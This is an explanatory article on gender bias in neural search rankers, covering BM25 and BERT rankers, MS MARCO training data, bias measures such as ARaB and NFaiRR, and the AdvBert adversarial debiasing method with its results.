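# Training neural search rankers to be fair: adversarial methods, bias-aware losses and the trade-off with relevance

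## How neural search ranking works and what counts as an unfair result

A neural ranker is a neural network that scores documents for a query so that a search engine can show the best ones first. Google and Microsoft both announced in 2019 that they had put such networks into web search, according to Lin, Nogueira and Yates in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020). Ranking systems also order job candidates and images. A ranker learns from examples of what people found relevant, or useful as an answer to the query. From the same examples, it can also learn to place one social group above another, or to prefer texts that describe a profession as belonging to one sex. Researchers who work on fair ranking try to remove these tendencies while losing as little relevance as possible. A trait that should not skew the results, such as gender or ethnicity, is called a protected attribute.

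*Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents* (Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl, 2021) gives the example query "how important is a governor?", which doesn't refer to men or women. Of the neural ranker's top three passages, the first describes the governor as a visible official who commands media attention, and the third is about a Governor-General's duty to guard the constitution. Neither mentions a gender. The second calls the governor a "little president" and uses "he" and "his" to refer to the governor.

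### From the query to a ranked list

The search starts from a large collection, here 8.8 million short passages, and a cheap method for discarding nearly all of them. That method is usually BM25, a formula from the 1990s that rewards a passage for each query word it contains. In the form that Lin and colleagues give, the score of document $d$ for query $q$ is

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q\cap d}\log\frac{N-\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}{\mathrm{df}(t)+0.5}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{\mathrm{tf}(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{l_d}{L}\right)}$$

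The sum runs over the words $t$ that the query and document share. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection and $\mathrm{df}(t)$ is the number that contain $t$, so the logarithm gives rare words a high weight. $\mathrm{tf}(t,d)$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in the document, $l_d/L$ is the document's length relative to the average, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants that the engineer sets. If 10,000 of the passages contain "governor" and 200,000 contain "important", the logarithms are 6.8 and 3.8, so "governor" counts for nearly twice as much. In a passage of average length, with $k_1$ at 0.9, one occurrence of "governor" contributes 6.8 to the score, two contribute 8.9, and the contribution never exceeds 12.9, however often the word is repeated.

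Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive sums of this kind from the principle that an engine serves a user best if it sorts documents by their probability of being relevant. Turning this principle into a formula that a machine can compute quickly requires strong assumptions. One is that words occur independently once we know whether a document is relevant. Another is that we can judge a document's relevance without looking at any other document. They concede that this second assumption is arguable. It matters a good deal for fairness, because some kinds of unfairness exist only in the comparison between documents.

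The word "he" is not in the governor query, so under BM25 it adds nothing to a passage's score. Passages about male governors can still rank higher, but only because of their length or the query words they contain. This literal matching is also BM25's main weakness. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who asks for the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* when the passage with the answer uses the word "villain".

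A slower but better model therefore reorders the passages BM25 has found. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) built the first such reranker based on BERT, a language network from Google that represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Their model is a cross-encoder, so it reads the query and passage together as one string of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). BERT condenses the pair into a single vector, and another layer converts this into the probability that the passage is relevant. The model scores each of 1,000 BM25 candidates separately in this way, and the engine sorts them by score. Every word in the passage now contributes to the score, including words like "he". If male wording was correlated with relevance in the training examples, the network can learn to score passages that contain it higher.

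A reranker can only reorder the documents it receives. If all the candidate documents for the governor query described men, no reranker could produce a balanced list. NFaiRR, a fairness score from Rekabsaz and colleagues, therefore compares a ranking with the fairest possible order of the same candidates.

Running a cross-encoder over the whole collection would take 8.8 million passes through the network for a single query, and the cost of each pass grows with the square of the text's length, as Zerveas explains in *Improving Information Retrieval through Contextual Ranking with Large Language Models* (2024). A dual encoder gets round this by turning query and passage into separate vectors. Karpukhin and colleagues used two BERT networks, one for questions and one for passages, each with an output of 768 numbers, and scored a pair by the dot product:

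$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p)=E_Q(q)^{\top}E_P(p)$$

The passage vectors do not depend on the query, so an engine can compute them once, in advance (21 million of them in this case, for Wikipedia). At search time it encodes only the question and looks up the nearest passages. "Villain" can now match "bad guy", because training can move the vectors of the two texts close together. However, the network never processes the query and passage together, and cross-encoders typically rank better. In a cross-encoder, gender information can be in the joint vector of query and passage, while in a dual encoder it can be in a passage vector that stays the same for every query.

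### Training and testing on MS MARCO

Both designs need training examples, and a common source is MS MARCO, a dataset that Microsoft built from questions typed into its search engine Bing. In *MS MARCO*, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) describe sampling about a million questions and having Bing retrieve around ten passages for each. Human editors then wrote an answer and marked the passages they had used. Together, the passages form the collection of 8,841,823. The training set for ranking has 502,939 queries and 532,761 marked passages, an average of 1.06 per query.

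The editors did not have to mark every passage that answered the question, and Bajaj and colleagues warn that the collection probably contains unmarked answers. The irrelevant examples are even less reliable, because the organisers drew them from unmarked BM25 results and nobody checked that they fail to answer the question. A gender-free passage that explains why governors matter may therefore enter training as a wrong answer because the editor used a different passage.

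The standard test score, MRR@10 (mean reciprocal rank), relies on these same sparse labels. For each query, we take 1 divided by the position of the first passage labelled relevant, or 0 if there is none in the top ten, and then average over all queries. If the first such passage is at position 1 for one query, at position 4 for a second and outside the top ten for a third, MRR@10 is (1 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.42. In January 2019, Microsoft's BM25 baseline scored 0.165 on the test queries, and Nogueira and Cho's reranker scored 0.359.

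Suppose a fairer ranker lifts a gender-free passage from second place to first, above the one marked relevant. The score for that query drops from 1 to 0.5, even if readers would find the new first passage just as good. So part of any drop in relevance measured for a fairness method on MS MARCO may come from missing labels, and we cannot tell from MRR@10 alone how large that part is. Lin and colleagues report that human assessors often overlap on only about 60% of their relevance judgements, but that competing systems come out in nearly the same order whichever assessor's labels are used. They add that missing labels are harmless only if they do not systematically favour one system over another. A fairness method changes rankings in one particular direction, so it is hard to be confident that this condition holds.

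### Two ways to score a mistake

Training adjusts the network to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the network's scores are from the labels. Nogueira and Cho used a pointwise loss, which treats each passage as a separate yes-or-no question. Many fairness methods start from one of two other losses.

The pairwise loss takes a relevant passage $d^+$ and an irrelevant one $d^-$ and asks the first to outscore the second by at least a margin $m$:

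$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\max\bigl(0,\;m-s(q,d^+)+s(q,d^-)\bigr)$$

Suppose the three governor passages score 2, 1 and 0, the margin is 1, and the editor marked the second passage, the one with "he". (The scores and the mark are invented for the example.) Pairing the marked passage with the first gives a loss of 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, so training will push the marked passage's score up and the other's down. The marked passage leads the third by exactly the margin, so the loss for that pair is 0 and nothing changes.

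A list-wise loss looks at all the candidates for a query at once. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, argued for this on the ground that ranking is a task about lists, which training on pairs ignores. Their method, ListNet, turns the scores $s$ and the labels $y$ each into a set of probabilities that add up to 1, and measures how far apart the two sets are. Zerveas, Rekabsaz and colleagues (2021), in *CODER*, applied it to dual encoders with 1,000 candidates per query, in the form

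$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(y)_i\,\log\frac{\sigma(y)_i}{\sigma(s)_i},\qquad \sigma(s)_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

They set the label of every unmarked passage to minus infinity. If only one passage is marked, its target probability is therefore 1, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the ranker gives it. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is 1.41 if the second passage is marked and 0.41 if the first is. The push on each score equals the gap between the passage's current probability and its target. With the second passage marked, its score is pushed up by 0.76, the first passage's score down by 0.67, and the third's, which the pairwise loss did not move, down by 0.09.

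Neither formula includes gender. Here both losses promote the passage with "he" because an editor happened to mark it, and they would promote the first passage if the editor had marked that one instead. Over half a million queries, the network learns whatever patterns exist in the editors' choices and Bing's candidates. The list-wise loss has one advantage for fairness work, because the balance of a result page depends on many passages and a pairwise loss compares only two at a time.

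### Skewed content and skewed exposure

"Unfair" has two meanings in this literature, and papers often don't distinguish between them. In the governor example, the content is skewed and gives a distorted picture of a group. Nobody is competing for a place in the list, and no woman loses a job when the second passage appears. Rekabsaz and colleagues call this a representational harm, and they take it seriously because users tend to accept search results as a description of the world.

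The other meaning of an unfair result concerns the ranking of people, or of things that belong to people. Suppose a recruiter searches for candidates and finds two men and two women who are equally suitable, and the ranker lists the men first. Items lower in a list get less attention, and position $i$ is commonly assumed to receive attention in proportion to $1/\log_2(1+i)$, which gives 1, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.43 for the first four places. The men then receive 1.63 in total and the women 0.93, although all four are equally suitable. The attention an item can expect from its position is called its exposure, so this kind of unfairness is called skewed exposure. The harm is allocational, meaning that it affects who gets opportunities. As examples, Rekabsaz and colleagues point to earlier studies of a talent search platform and of commercial résumé search engines.

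A natural measure of skewed content is neutrality, which scores each document from 0 to 1. A passage scores 1 if it mentions no gender or mentions both equally, and 0 if it mentions only one. This suits the governor query because a good answer doesn't need to mention gender, so an engine can improve the results page by preferring passages that don't. It makes no sense for a query such as "who was the first female governor?", where the right answer has to mention a woman. It is also debatable whether a passage that calls the governor "she" should score 0, the same as one that says "he", since it arguably works against the stereotype. ARaB, a signed measure of whether male or female words dominate the top results, lets a "she" passage and a "he" passage offset each other.

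Neutrality is the wrong measure for the recruiter's list. A profile that refers to a woman as "she" or a man as "he" would score 0, even though it isn't biased. A list of such profiles that alternated perfectly between women and men would therefore get the worst possible score, while a list of only men whose profiles contain no gendered words would get the best. Fairness in the recruiter's case depends on which group each person belongs to and where each group ranks, and neutrality measures neither. Exposure is of little use in the governor case, because a passage about a public office has no gender and gains nothing from being ranked first.

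Image search falls somewhere in between. The concern with results for "nurse" is their content, since the people pictured are not applying for anything. But a photograph of one person usually shows one gender, so balance usually has to come from the list as a whole.

### Where one can intervene

Rekabsaz and colleagues group the remedies by the stage at which they act. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by removing gendered words or rebalancing the examples, and leaves the network and its loss unchanged.

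In-processing changes the training objective. The simplest version adds a term to the loss,

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{relevance}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{bias}}$$

where the fairness weight $\lambda$ sets how much relevance the designer will give up for fairness. Adversarial training also belongs here: a second network tries to read the protected attribute from the ranker's vectors, and the ranker learns to make it fail. Either way the engine needs no extra step once training is over, but a designer who wants a different balance generally has to train again.

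Post-processing reorders the ranker's finished list without changing the ranker, for example by moving the passage with "he" down a few places. It needs no retraining, and operators can adjust its strength at any time. But for every search, it requires data on how neutral each candidate passage is or which group each person belongs to, and in hiring that data may be unavailable or its use may not be permitted.

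## Measuring gender bias in retrieved text, and what untreated rankers show

To tell whether a training method has made a ranker fairer, researchers need to measure how skewed its results were beforehand. In text search, they nearly always do this by counting words. They list female words ("she", "woman", "her") and male words ("he", "man", "him"), count both in the top results, and turn the counts into a score. The common measures differ in whether male and female words can cancel each other out, which is probably the main reason two early studies of ordinary rankers reached opposite conclusions about neural networks.

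### ARaB and the LIWC measure

Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, measured bias with ARaB, or average rank bias. They use 32 words for each gender and give every passage a male magnitude $m$ and a female magnitude $f$. In the Boolean version, $m$ is 1 if the passage contains any male word and 0 if it contains none. In the term-frequency version, $m$ is the sum of the logarithms of the male words' counts. (As the formula is printed, a word that occurs only once adds log 1, which is 0.) The bias of the top $x$ results is the average difference between the two magnitudes, and ARaB averages this over every cutoff from 1 to $t$:

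$$\mathrm{RaB}_x(q)=\frac{1}{x}\sum_{i=1}^{x}(m_i-f_i),\qquad \mathrm{ARaB}_t(q)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{x=1}^{t}\mathrm{RaB}_x(q)$$

A ranker's score is the mean over all queries. It is positive when male words dominate and negative when female words do.

In the governor example, only the second of the three passages has gendered words, and they are male. The Boolean RaB is 0 for the top passage, 0.5 for the top two and 0.33 for the top three, so ARaB is 0.28. If the "he" passage were first, ARaB would be 0.61. If another query returns a "she" passage in second place, it scores −0.28, and the ranker's average over the two queries is 0.

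The sign of ARaB needs checking in each paper. *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures* (Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2022) prints the formula as female minus male, although it too describes positive values as male. ARaB also doesn't correct for gender imbalance in the collection, so even a random order will score above 0 if the collection contains more male text than female text. Rekabsaz and Schedl point this out, but argue that it does no harm when all the rankers search the same passages.

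Some later papers add a measure based on LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a toolkit that psychologists use to score texts on more than 70 attributes. In *A Regularization Framework for Gender Bias Mitigation in Dense Neural Rankers*, Seyedsalehi, Zihayat and Bagheri use it to count references to men and women in the retrieved passages. Lower scores are better.

### Neutrality and NFaiRR

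Rekabsaz and colleagues took a different route in 2021 and scored each passage for balance, whichever gender it favours. They lengthened the list to 158 words per gender, partly by adding first names that belong to one sex in at least 75% of US births. If a passage contains $F$ female and $M$ male words, its neutrality is

$$\omega(d)=1-\left|\frac{F}{F+M}-\frac{1}{2}\right|-\left|\frac{M}{F+M}-\frac{1}{2}\right|$$

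A passage with 6 female and 4 male words has a neutrality score of 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. Passages with at most one gendered word count as fully neutral, so that a stray word doesn't determine the score. If a passage's only gendered word is "he", it scores 1, and adding a second "he" lowers the score to 0.

To score a list, we weight each neutrality by its position, add up, and divide by the best total that any order of the candidates could reach:

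$$\mathrm{NFaiRR}(q)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{t}\omega(d_i)/\log_2(1+i)}{\text{the same sum for the best order}}$$

Suppose a ranker returns three passages with neutralities 1, 0 and 0.8, in that order. With weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5, the sum is 1 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.4. The best order is 1, 0.8, 0, with a sum of 1.50, so NFaiRR is 1.4/1.50 = 0.93. The score is high despite a completely one-sided passage in second place because there were only three candidates. If the ranker had chosen from 200 passages, at least three of them with neutrality 1, the best possible sum would be 2.13 and the same list would score 0.66. NFaiRR values from different papers are hard to compare because researchers normalise against different sets of passages.

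The 2021 framework includes a useful baseline, the score a random order of the candidates would get on average. Computing it requires no shuffling, because the expected neutrality at every position is the average for the whole set. The expected sum is therefore that average times the sum of the weights. If the candidates include enough neutral passages to fill the top ten, the baseline equals the average neutrality of all the candidates.

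### How researchers chose the queries

Rekabsaz and Schedl needed queries that don't refer to gender, which rules out ones such as "who was oprah winfrey". They ran every query in a large test portion of MS MARCO through seven rankers, six of them neural. For each ranker, they listed the 500 queries with the most male results and the 500 with the most female results. The fourteen lists together contained 3,924 different queries. Three paid crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled each query, and the majority label counted. This gave 1,202 male queries, 742 female ones, 41 that involve other or several genders, and 1,765 "non-gendered" ones, which became the standard test set.

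Each of these 1,765 queries is in the set because at least one ranker gave it unusually gendered results, so the bias measured on them will be higher than in everyday search. Twelve of the fourteen lists came from neural rankers, so the set probably includes disproportionately many queries on which neural networks do badly.

The smaller set, from 2021, is a selection from these. Two postdoctoral researchers with expertise in bias each judged whether biased results for the non-gendered queries would be "socially problematic". They looked for queries about education, careers, health, violence and exploitation, social inequality or politics, where skewed results could reinforce expectations about men and women. The set contains the 215 queries that both researchers selected, including the governor query, "when do babies start eating whole foods" and "how do i figure my normal bmi". For the last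 one, they reasoned that female-skewed results would suggest that watching one's weight matters more for women, and might encourage men to live unhealthily. Other people might well have chosen differently, and the pair published their reasons so that others could extend the set.

They also picked 30 queries from the 2019 round of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. Nobody had screened these queries for gendered results.

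### Two studies with opposite results

Every ranker that Rekabsaz and Schedl tested in 2020 showed a male bias on the 1,765 queries, and the neural rankers were more biased than BM25 in all but 4 of 96 comparisons. On the Boolean version of ARaB, measured over the top ten results, BM25 scored 0.031, BERT-Base 0.057 and BERT-Large 0.054. For networks other than BERT, starting from pre-trained word vectors usually increased the bias, which suggests that some of it comes from the text used to train those vectors.

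These differences are small. The Boolean RaB for the top ten was 0.039 for BM25, which means that the share of passages with a male word was 3.9 percentage points above the share with a female word. For BERT-Base the figure was 5.6 points. The 1.7-point difference between the two rankers amounts to roughly one extra male passage for every six pages of ten results. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that averaging over queries hides how much individual queries differ.

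A year later, Rekabsaz and colleagues measured NFaiRR on the 215 sensitive queries and found BM25 close to the bottom, with 0.786. Two small BERT rankers scored 0.852 and 0.854, and the older neural rankers were in between. A random order of the same 200 candidates scored 0.948, and a random draw from the entire collection scored 0.971. If we read these scores as average neutralities, gendered wording takes up about 5% of the weight in a random order, 15% in BERT's top ten and 21% in BM25's. BERT was less neutral than chance but clearly more neutral than BM25, a gap that Rekabsaz and colleagues attributed to noisier results from the older methods.

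The two studies used different queries, word lists and sizes of BERT, any of which might explain their disagreement. Results in *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2024) rule out the queries. The paper reports NFaiRR for BM25 and ten neural rankers on both sets of queries, and BM25 came last on each.

| Queries | Measure (top ten) | BM25 | BERT rankers | Source |
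|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,765 gender-neutral | Boolean ARaB (0 is balanced) | 0.031 | 0.054–0.057 | Rekabsaz and Schedl |
| 1,765 gender-neutral | NFaiRR (1 is best) | 0.723 | 0.779 | Abolghasemi and colleagues |
| 215 sensitive | NFaiRR | 0.807 | 0.890 | Abolghasemi and colleagues |
| 215 sensitive | NFaiRR | 0.786 | 0.852–0.854 | Rekabsaz and colleagues |
| 30 from TREC | NFaiRR | 0.984 | 0.967–0.974 | Rekabsaz and colleagues |

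The measures are therefore the most likely cause. For example, out of 100 results, BM25 might return 16 with only male words, 12 with only female words and 72 with neither, while BERT returns 14, 8 and 78. These counts are invented but close to the published averages on the 1,765 queries. BERT returns fewer gendered passages, so its NFaiRR is higher. But it loses more female passages than male ones, which widens the gap between them from 4 to 6, so its ARaB is higher too. Both studies can be right, because neural rankers may return less gendered text while the gendered text they do return is more skewed towards men.

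Results from a single ranker were similar. Seyedsalehi and colleagues tested a small BERT ranker on both query sets before any debiasing. Its term-frequency ARaB was 0.17 on the 215 sensitive queries and 0.11 on the 1,765, which indicates more bias on the sensitive queries. Two other measures indicated less bias on the sensitive queries: NFaiRR, where higher is fairer, was 0.81 against 0.72, and LIWC, where lower is fairer, was 0.99 against 1.60.

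*Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a small check with human labels. Three crowd workers labelled each passage retrieved for 20 queries from each set as male, female or neutral. I calculate from the published scores that neutral passages received 48% of the exposure under BM25 and 59% under BERT-Large on the gender-neutral queries, and 76% and 82% on the sensitive ones. This supports the NFaiRR result. It doesn't support the 2020 finding of a stronger lean, because the overall gap between male and female exposure was smaller for BERT-Large on both sets (0.009 against 0.035, and 0.040 against 0.054). Within single queries the gap was far larger, around 0.26 and 0.29 on the gender-neutral set, so queries that lean male and queries that lean female presumably cancel in the overall figure. Twenty queries are too few to overturn the 2020 finding, but I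 would trust it less than the finding about neutrality.

Even the neutrality finding may not hold for ordinary queries. On the 30 TREC queries, BM25 scored slightly higher than BERT, and all the rankers scored close to the maximum.

None of these scores measures whether a ranker responds to gendered words. Abolghasemi and colleagues tested this by swapping the gender of the words in the collection ("he" became "she", "son" became "daughter", John got a woman's name) and running the queries again. They compared the old and new top tens with a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical lists. BM25 scored 0.973 and BERT 0.951 on the 215 queries, and 0.976 and 0.974 on the 1,765. BM25 reacted least to the swap but returned the least neutral results, so its skew seems to come mostly from which passages contain the query's words. BERT reacted slightly more to gender and still returned more neutral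 results. Abolghasemi and colleagues leave open whether its sensitivity to gender contributes to those more neutral results.

### Whether neutral passages are just less relevant

A random order scores better on gender bias than every untreated ranker on the 215 queries. One possible reason is that passages about people tend to contain pronouns. If the best answers are often about people and the poor candidates are about something else, a good ranker will look less neutral than a bad one.

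Rekabsaz and colleagues took each ranker's list, moved the passages marked as relevant to the top, and recomputed NFaiRR. The score rose by 0.023 for BM25 and by 0.006 for the two BERT rankers. It fell by 0.008 and 0.014 for two versions of AdvBert, a ranker they had trained to discard gender information. They concluded that the changes followed no particular pattern.

Moving passages up raises the score only if they are more neutral than the passages they displace, so the marked passages are, on average, more neutral than BERT's top results and less neutral than AdvBert's. The score would stay the same at an NFaiRR of about 0.88, which I think gives a rough estimate of how neutral the marked passages are. That is well below the 0.948 of a random order, so part of the random order's advantage comes from passages that don't answer the question. But it is above BERT's 0.85 and far above BM25's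 0.786, so relevance can't fully explain the skew in BERT's and BM25's results.

The TREC queries give a clearer result because assessors marked enough passages as relevant to fill the whole top ten. Moving those passages to the top gives every ranker a neutrality score of 0.964 or 0.965, compared with 0.987 for a random order, so relevant passages are again somewhat less neutral than the candidates as a whole. The untreated BERT rankers, at 0.967 and 0.974, were already about as neutral as the relevant passages.

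The estimate of 0.88 is limited by MS MARCO's sparse labels, because some of the good answers that the editors left unmarked may be more neutral. The labels may also be gender-biased themselves, a possibility that Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2021) set out to examine in *Exploring Gender Biases in Information Retrieval Relevance Judgement Datasets*.

### How far the measures can be trusted

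Klasnja and colleagues sorted the 1,765 queries by the gender bias of their BM25 results, once using ARaB and once using NFaiRR, and split each ordering into four equal groups. The two measures agreed fairly well on the most and least biased groups. In the two middle groups, only about half of the queries matched, compared with the quarter expected by chance. A paper that reports an improvement on one measure has therefore not shown an improvement on the other.

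The scores also depend on the word list. When Klasnja and colleagues kept a random 25%, 50% or 75% of the words, all the measures changed noticeably, NFaiRR more than ARaB. With fewer words, the scores bunched together, making queries hard to tell apart. They also found that all the measures correlate most strongly with LIWC's count of male references, and suggested that NFaiRR may itself be biased towards men. I don't find this persuasive because the formula treats the two genders identically. If most one-sided passages in the collection refer to men, an unbiased measure would show the same correlation.

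Abolghasemi and colleagues object to scoring passages one at a time, because a list that alternates between men and women, like the recruiter's, then gets an NFaiRR of 0. Their alternative, TExFAIR, adds up the attention that male and female words receive over the entire list, so a passage about a woman can offset one about a man. Its correlation with NFaiRR across queries is only 0.34 to 0.55. BM25 still has the lowest TExFAIR score on both query sets, though the margin is small on the set of 1,765 queries (0.748, against 0.752 to 0.773 for the neural rankers). Most recent studies still use NFaiRR, according to Abolghasemi's *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (2026).

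Word counts can also miss the gender of the person a passage describes. Mousavian and colleagues give the example of a clinical note about a nine-year-old boy who came in with "his mother", who had trouble with "her sons's hair". The male and female words balance, so the passage gets a neutrality of 1, although the patient is a boy. Across their 893 labelled MS MARCO passages, neutrality matched the human verdict 78% of the time. That is only 7 percentage points better than always answering "neutral", because the workers labelled 71% of the passages neutral. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1, was 0.39.

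The agreement was worse, at 0.27, on *Grep-BiasIR* (Krieg, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues, 2022), a collection of short texts built for studying gender bias in search. This may be partly because a single gendered word doesn't count, a rule that matters more in a short text. Language models did better when Mousavian and colleagues asked them to label the passages. GPT-4o had the best kappa on the short texts, at 0.86, and a small Llama model had the best on MS MARCO, at 0.57.

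In *Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison*, Ratz, Schedl and colleagues (2024) find existing measures highly sensitive to wording. Three of the four also helped develop ARaB or NFaiRR. Instead of analysing the passages, they propose comparing the results for a query with the results for explicitly gendered versions of it. If the results for a neutral query are much closer to those for the male version than to those for the female version, the ranker has in effect treated the query as male.

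Comparing lists may also work better in other languages. Nearly all the work described here is in English, where "engineer" has no gender and a short list of pronouns and nouns catches much of the gendered language. In Spanish the searcher has to type *ingeniero* or *ingeniera*, and in many languages ordinary objects have grammatical gender too. *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages* (2025) ranks the same jobs once for the masculine form of a title and once for the feminine form. The score is the overlap between the two lists, and 1 means that the form made no difference.

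The neutrality formula can take any number of groups, each with its own expected share, but the published word lists cover only men and women. A passage about a non-binary person who uses "they" therefore counts as mentioning no gender.

### Stereotypes without gendered words

The queries in the smaller set were chosen because biased results could reinforce stereotypes, but counting gendered words doesn't measure stereotyping. A passage about the obstacles women face when running for governor has a neutrality of 0, while one that advises nurses to be gentle and soldiers to be tough may contain no gendered words and so have a neutrality of 1.

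A related problem is that signed scores can cancel out across queries. A ranker that returns only men for the governor query and only women for the query about feeding babies follows both stereotypes perfectly, yet its ARaB over the two queries is 0. If it returned only men for both, it would break one of the stereotypes, but its ARaB would go up.

To detect stereotyping, a measure has to account for which gender people associate with the query. In *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020), Fabris and colleagues get these associations from word vectors, in which words such as "electrician" lie closer to one gender than to the other. They compute a position-weighted average of how gendered the retrieved documents are and compare it with how gendered the query is. In their toy example, a list with "The man is an electrician" above "The woman is an electrician" scores as slightly male because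 the higher position carries more weight. For a male-typed query, only male results count as reinforcement. The drawback is that the measure relies on whatever associations the word vectors picked up from text, including any that readers don't share.

Human labels have not yet filled the gap. Mousavian and colleagues told their workers to treat words such as "jewelry", "soldier" and "nurse" as neutral. The workers judged whether a passage explicitly talks about men or women, which is also what the word lists are meant to measure. Only user studies can show whether readers of these passages come away with a more stereotyped view of a profession.

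## Adversarial removal of gender information from the ranker

A cross-encoder computes its relevance score from a single vector. If that vector contained no information about whether the passage mentions men or women, the score couldn't depend on it. In 2021, Rekabsaz and colleagues trained a ranker called AdvBert to try to produce such a vector. For the governor query, AdvBert moved the passage with "he" from second place to eighth and kept the two gender-free passages near the top, at second and third.

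### How AdvBert works

AdvBert has three parts. The encoder $f$ is a BERT network that turns the query and passage into a vector, $z=f(q,d)$. The relevance head $g$ computes the relevance score as a weighted sum of the numbers in $z$. The encoder and relevance head together form an ordinary cross-encoder. Rekabsaz and colleagues added a gender classifier $h$, a small two-layer network that also takes $z$ as input and estimates the probability that the text is gendered.

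The classifier's labels come from the word lists. A query and passage count as gendered if the neutrality of their combined text is below 1. A passage with two male words therefore gets the same label as a passage with two female words, and the classifier does not learn which gender a text favours. The training does not directly discourage AdvBert from ranking male passages above female ones.

For each relevant passage $d^+$ and irrelevant passage $d^-$, the objective is

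$$\min_{f,g}\;\max_{h}\;\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}(q,d^+,d^-)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(q,d^+)-\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(q,d^-)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}$ is the pairwise relevance loss, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the classifier's loss, which is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The classifier maximises the expression by becoming as accurate as possible, because its loss enters with a minus sign. The encoder minimises the expression by lowering the relevance loss and raising the classifier's loss.

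A gradient reversal layer allows one ordinary training run to pursue both aims. Ganin and Lempitsky proposed it in 2015 to help networks cope with a change in the source of their data. The layer sits between $z$ and the classifier. In the forward pass, it leaves $z$ unchanged. In the backward pass, it multiplies the gradients from the classifier by $-\lambda$ before they reach the encoder. The classifier improves as usual, while the encoder changes in ways that make the classifier worse. The fairness weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the encoder is pushed to do this.

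Suppose one number in $z$ is high for passages about people, which are often both relevant and gendered. Suppose also that raising it lowers the relevance loss at a rate of 0.3 and the classifier's loss at a rate of 0.5 (both rates are invented). With $\lambda$ at 0.4, the relevance loss pushes the number up at 0.3 and the adversarial term pushes it down at 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it grows at a third of the rate it would without the classifier. With $\lambda$ at 0.8, the downward push is 0.4, so the number shrinks and the ranker loses a feature that helped it find relevant passages.

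This only works if the classifier can distinguish gendered from non-gendered examples. About 79% of the training data was non-gendered, so a classifier could be right 79% of the time by always answering "non-gendered", and its corrections would then not help the encoder remove gender information. In pilot runs, Rekabsaz and colleagues found that the method failed for this reason. They therefore built a balanced set from all the gendered examples and an equal number of randomly chosen non-gendered ones, about 42% of the original data.

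Training had three stages. They started with a BERT ranker already trained in the normal way on the full data. They then froze the encoder and relevance head and trained only the classifier on the balanced set, so that it could recognise gendered text before it influenced the ranker. Finally, they trained all three parts together on the balanced set for two epochs, or passes through the data. The smallest $\lambda$ they tried was 0.1. Without a run at 0, we can't separate the effect of the reversed corrections from that of two more epochs on data with an unusually high share of gendered text.

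### The 2021 results

Rekabsaz and colleagues tested small BERT networks with two and four layers. On the 215 sensitive queries, the most neutral version of the four-layer ranker raised NFaiRR from 0.854 to 0.931, closing about four-fifths of the gap to a random order of the same candidates (0.948). MRR fell by about a quarter, from 0.216 to 0.160, but stayed well above BM25's 0.107. For the two-layer ranker, NFaiRR rose from 0.852 to 0.915 and MRR fell from 0.188 to 0.149.

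The 30 TREC queries had little bias to remove. The four-layer ranker's NFaiRR rose from 0.974 to 0.988, while its NDCG@10 fell by 5%, from 0.672 to 0.636. NDCG@10 measures relevance and, unlike MRR, counts every relevant passage in the top ten. It gives more weight to passages in higher positions.

A less extreme version of AdvBert did much better on relevance. Because adversarial training fluctuates, the team saved the ranker at 20 points during each run. With four values of $\lambda$ for the four-layer network and eight for the two-layer one, they had 80 and 160 versions to choose from. They scored each version with

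$$F_\beta=(1+\beta^2)\,\frac{R\cdot N}{\beta^2R+N}$$

where $R$ is the version's NDCG@10 and $N$ its NFaiRR, both rescaled so that the worst version gets 0 and the best gets 1. A $\beta$ below 1 favours relevance, and a $\beta$ above 1 favours neutrality. Take two invented versions, one with $R$ = 0.86 and $N$ = 0.63 and the other with $R$ = 0.14 and $N$ = 1. With $\beta$ at 1 they score 0.73 and 0.25, so the first wins. With $\beta$ at 5 they score 0.64 and 0.81, and the second wins.

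The table gives the results for the four-layer ranker. Recall is the share of the marked passages that reach the top ten, and an asterisk indicates a statistically significant drop from the untreated ranker.

| Version | NFaiRR | MRR | NDCG@10 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated BERT | 0.854 | 0.216 | 0.252 | 0.406 |
| $\beta$ from 0.2 to 1 | 0.900 | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.434 |
| $\beta$ = 2 | 0.909 | 0.214 | 0.240 | 0.369 |
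| $\beta$ = 5 | 0.920 | 0.184* | 0.220* | 0.376 |
| Neutrality only | 0.931 | 0.160* | 0.197* | 0.360 |

In the second row, AdvBert closes half the gap to a random order with almost no loss in MRR. Rekabsaz and colleagues conclude that rankers can become significantly fairer "without significant loss in utility metrics".

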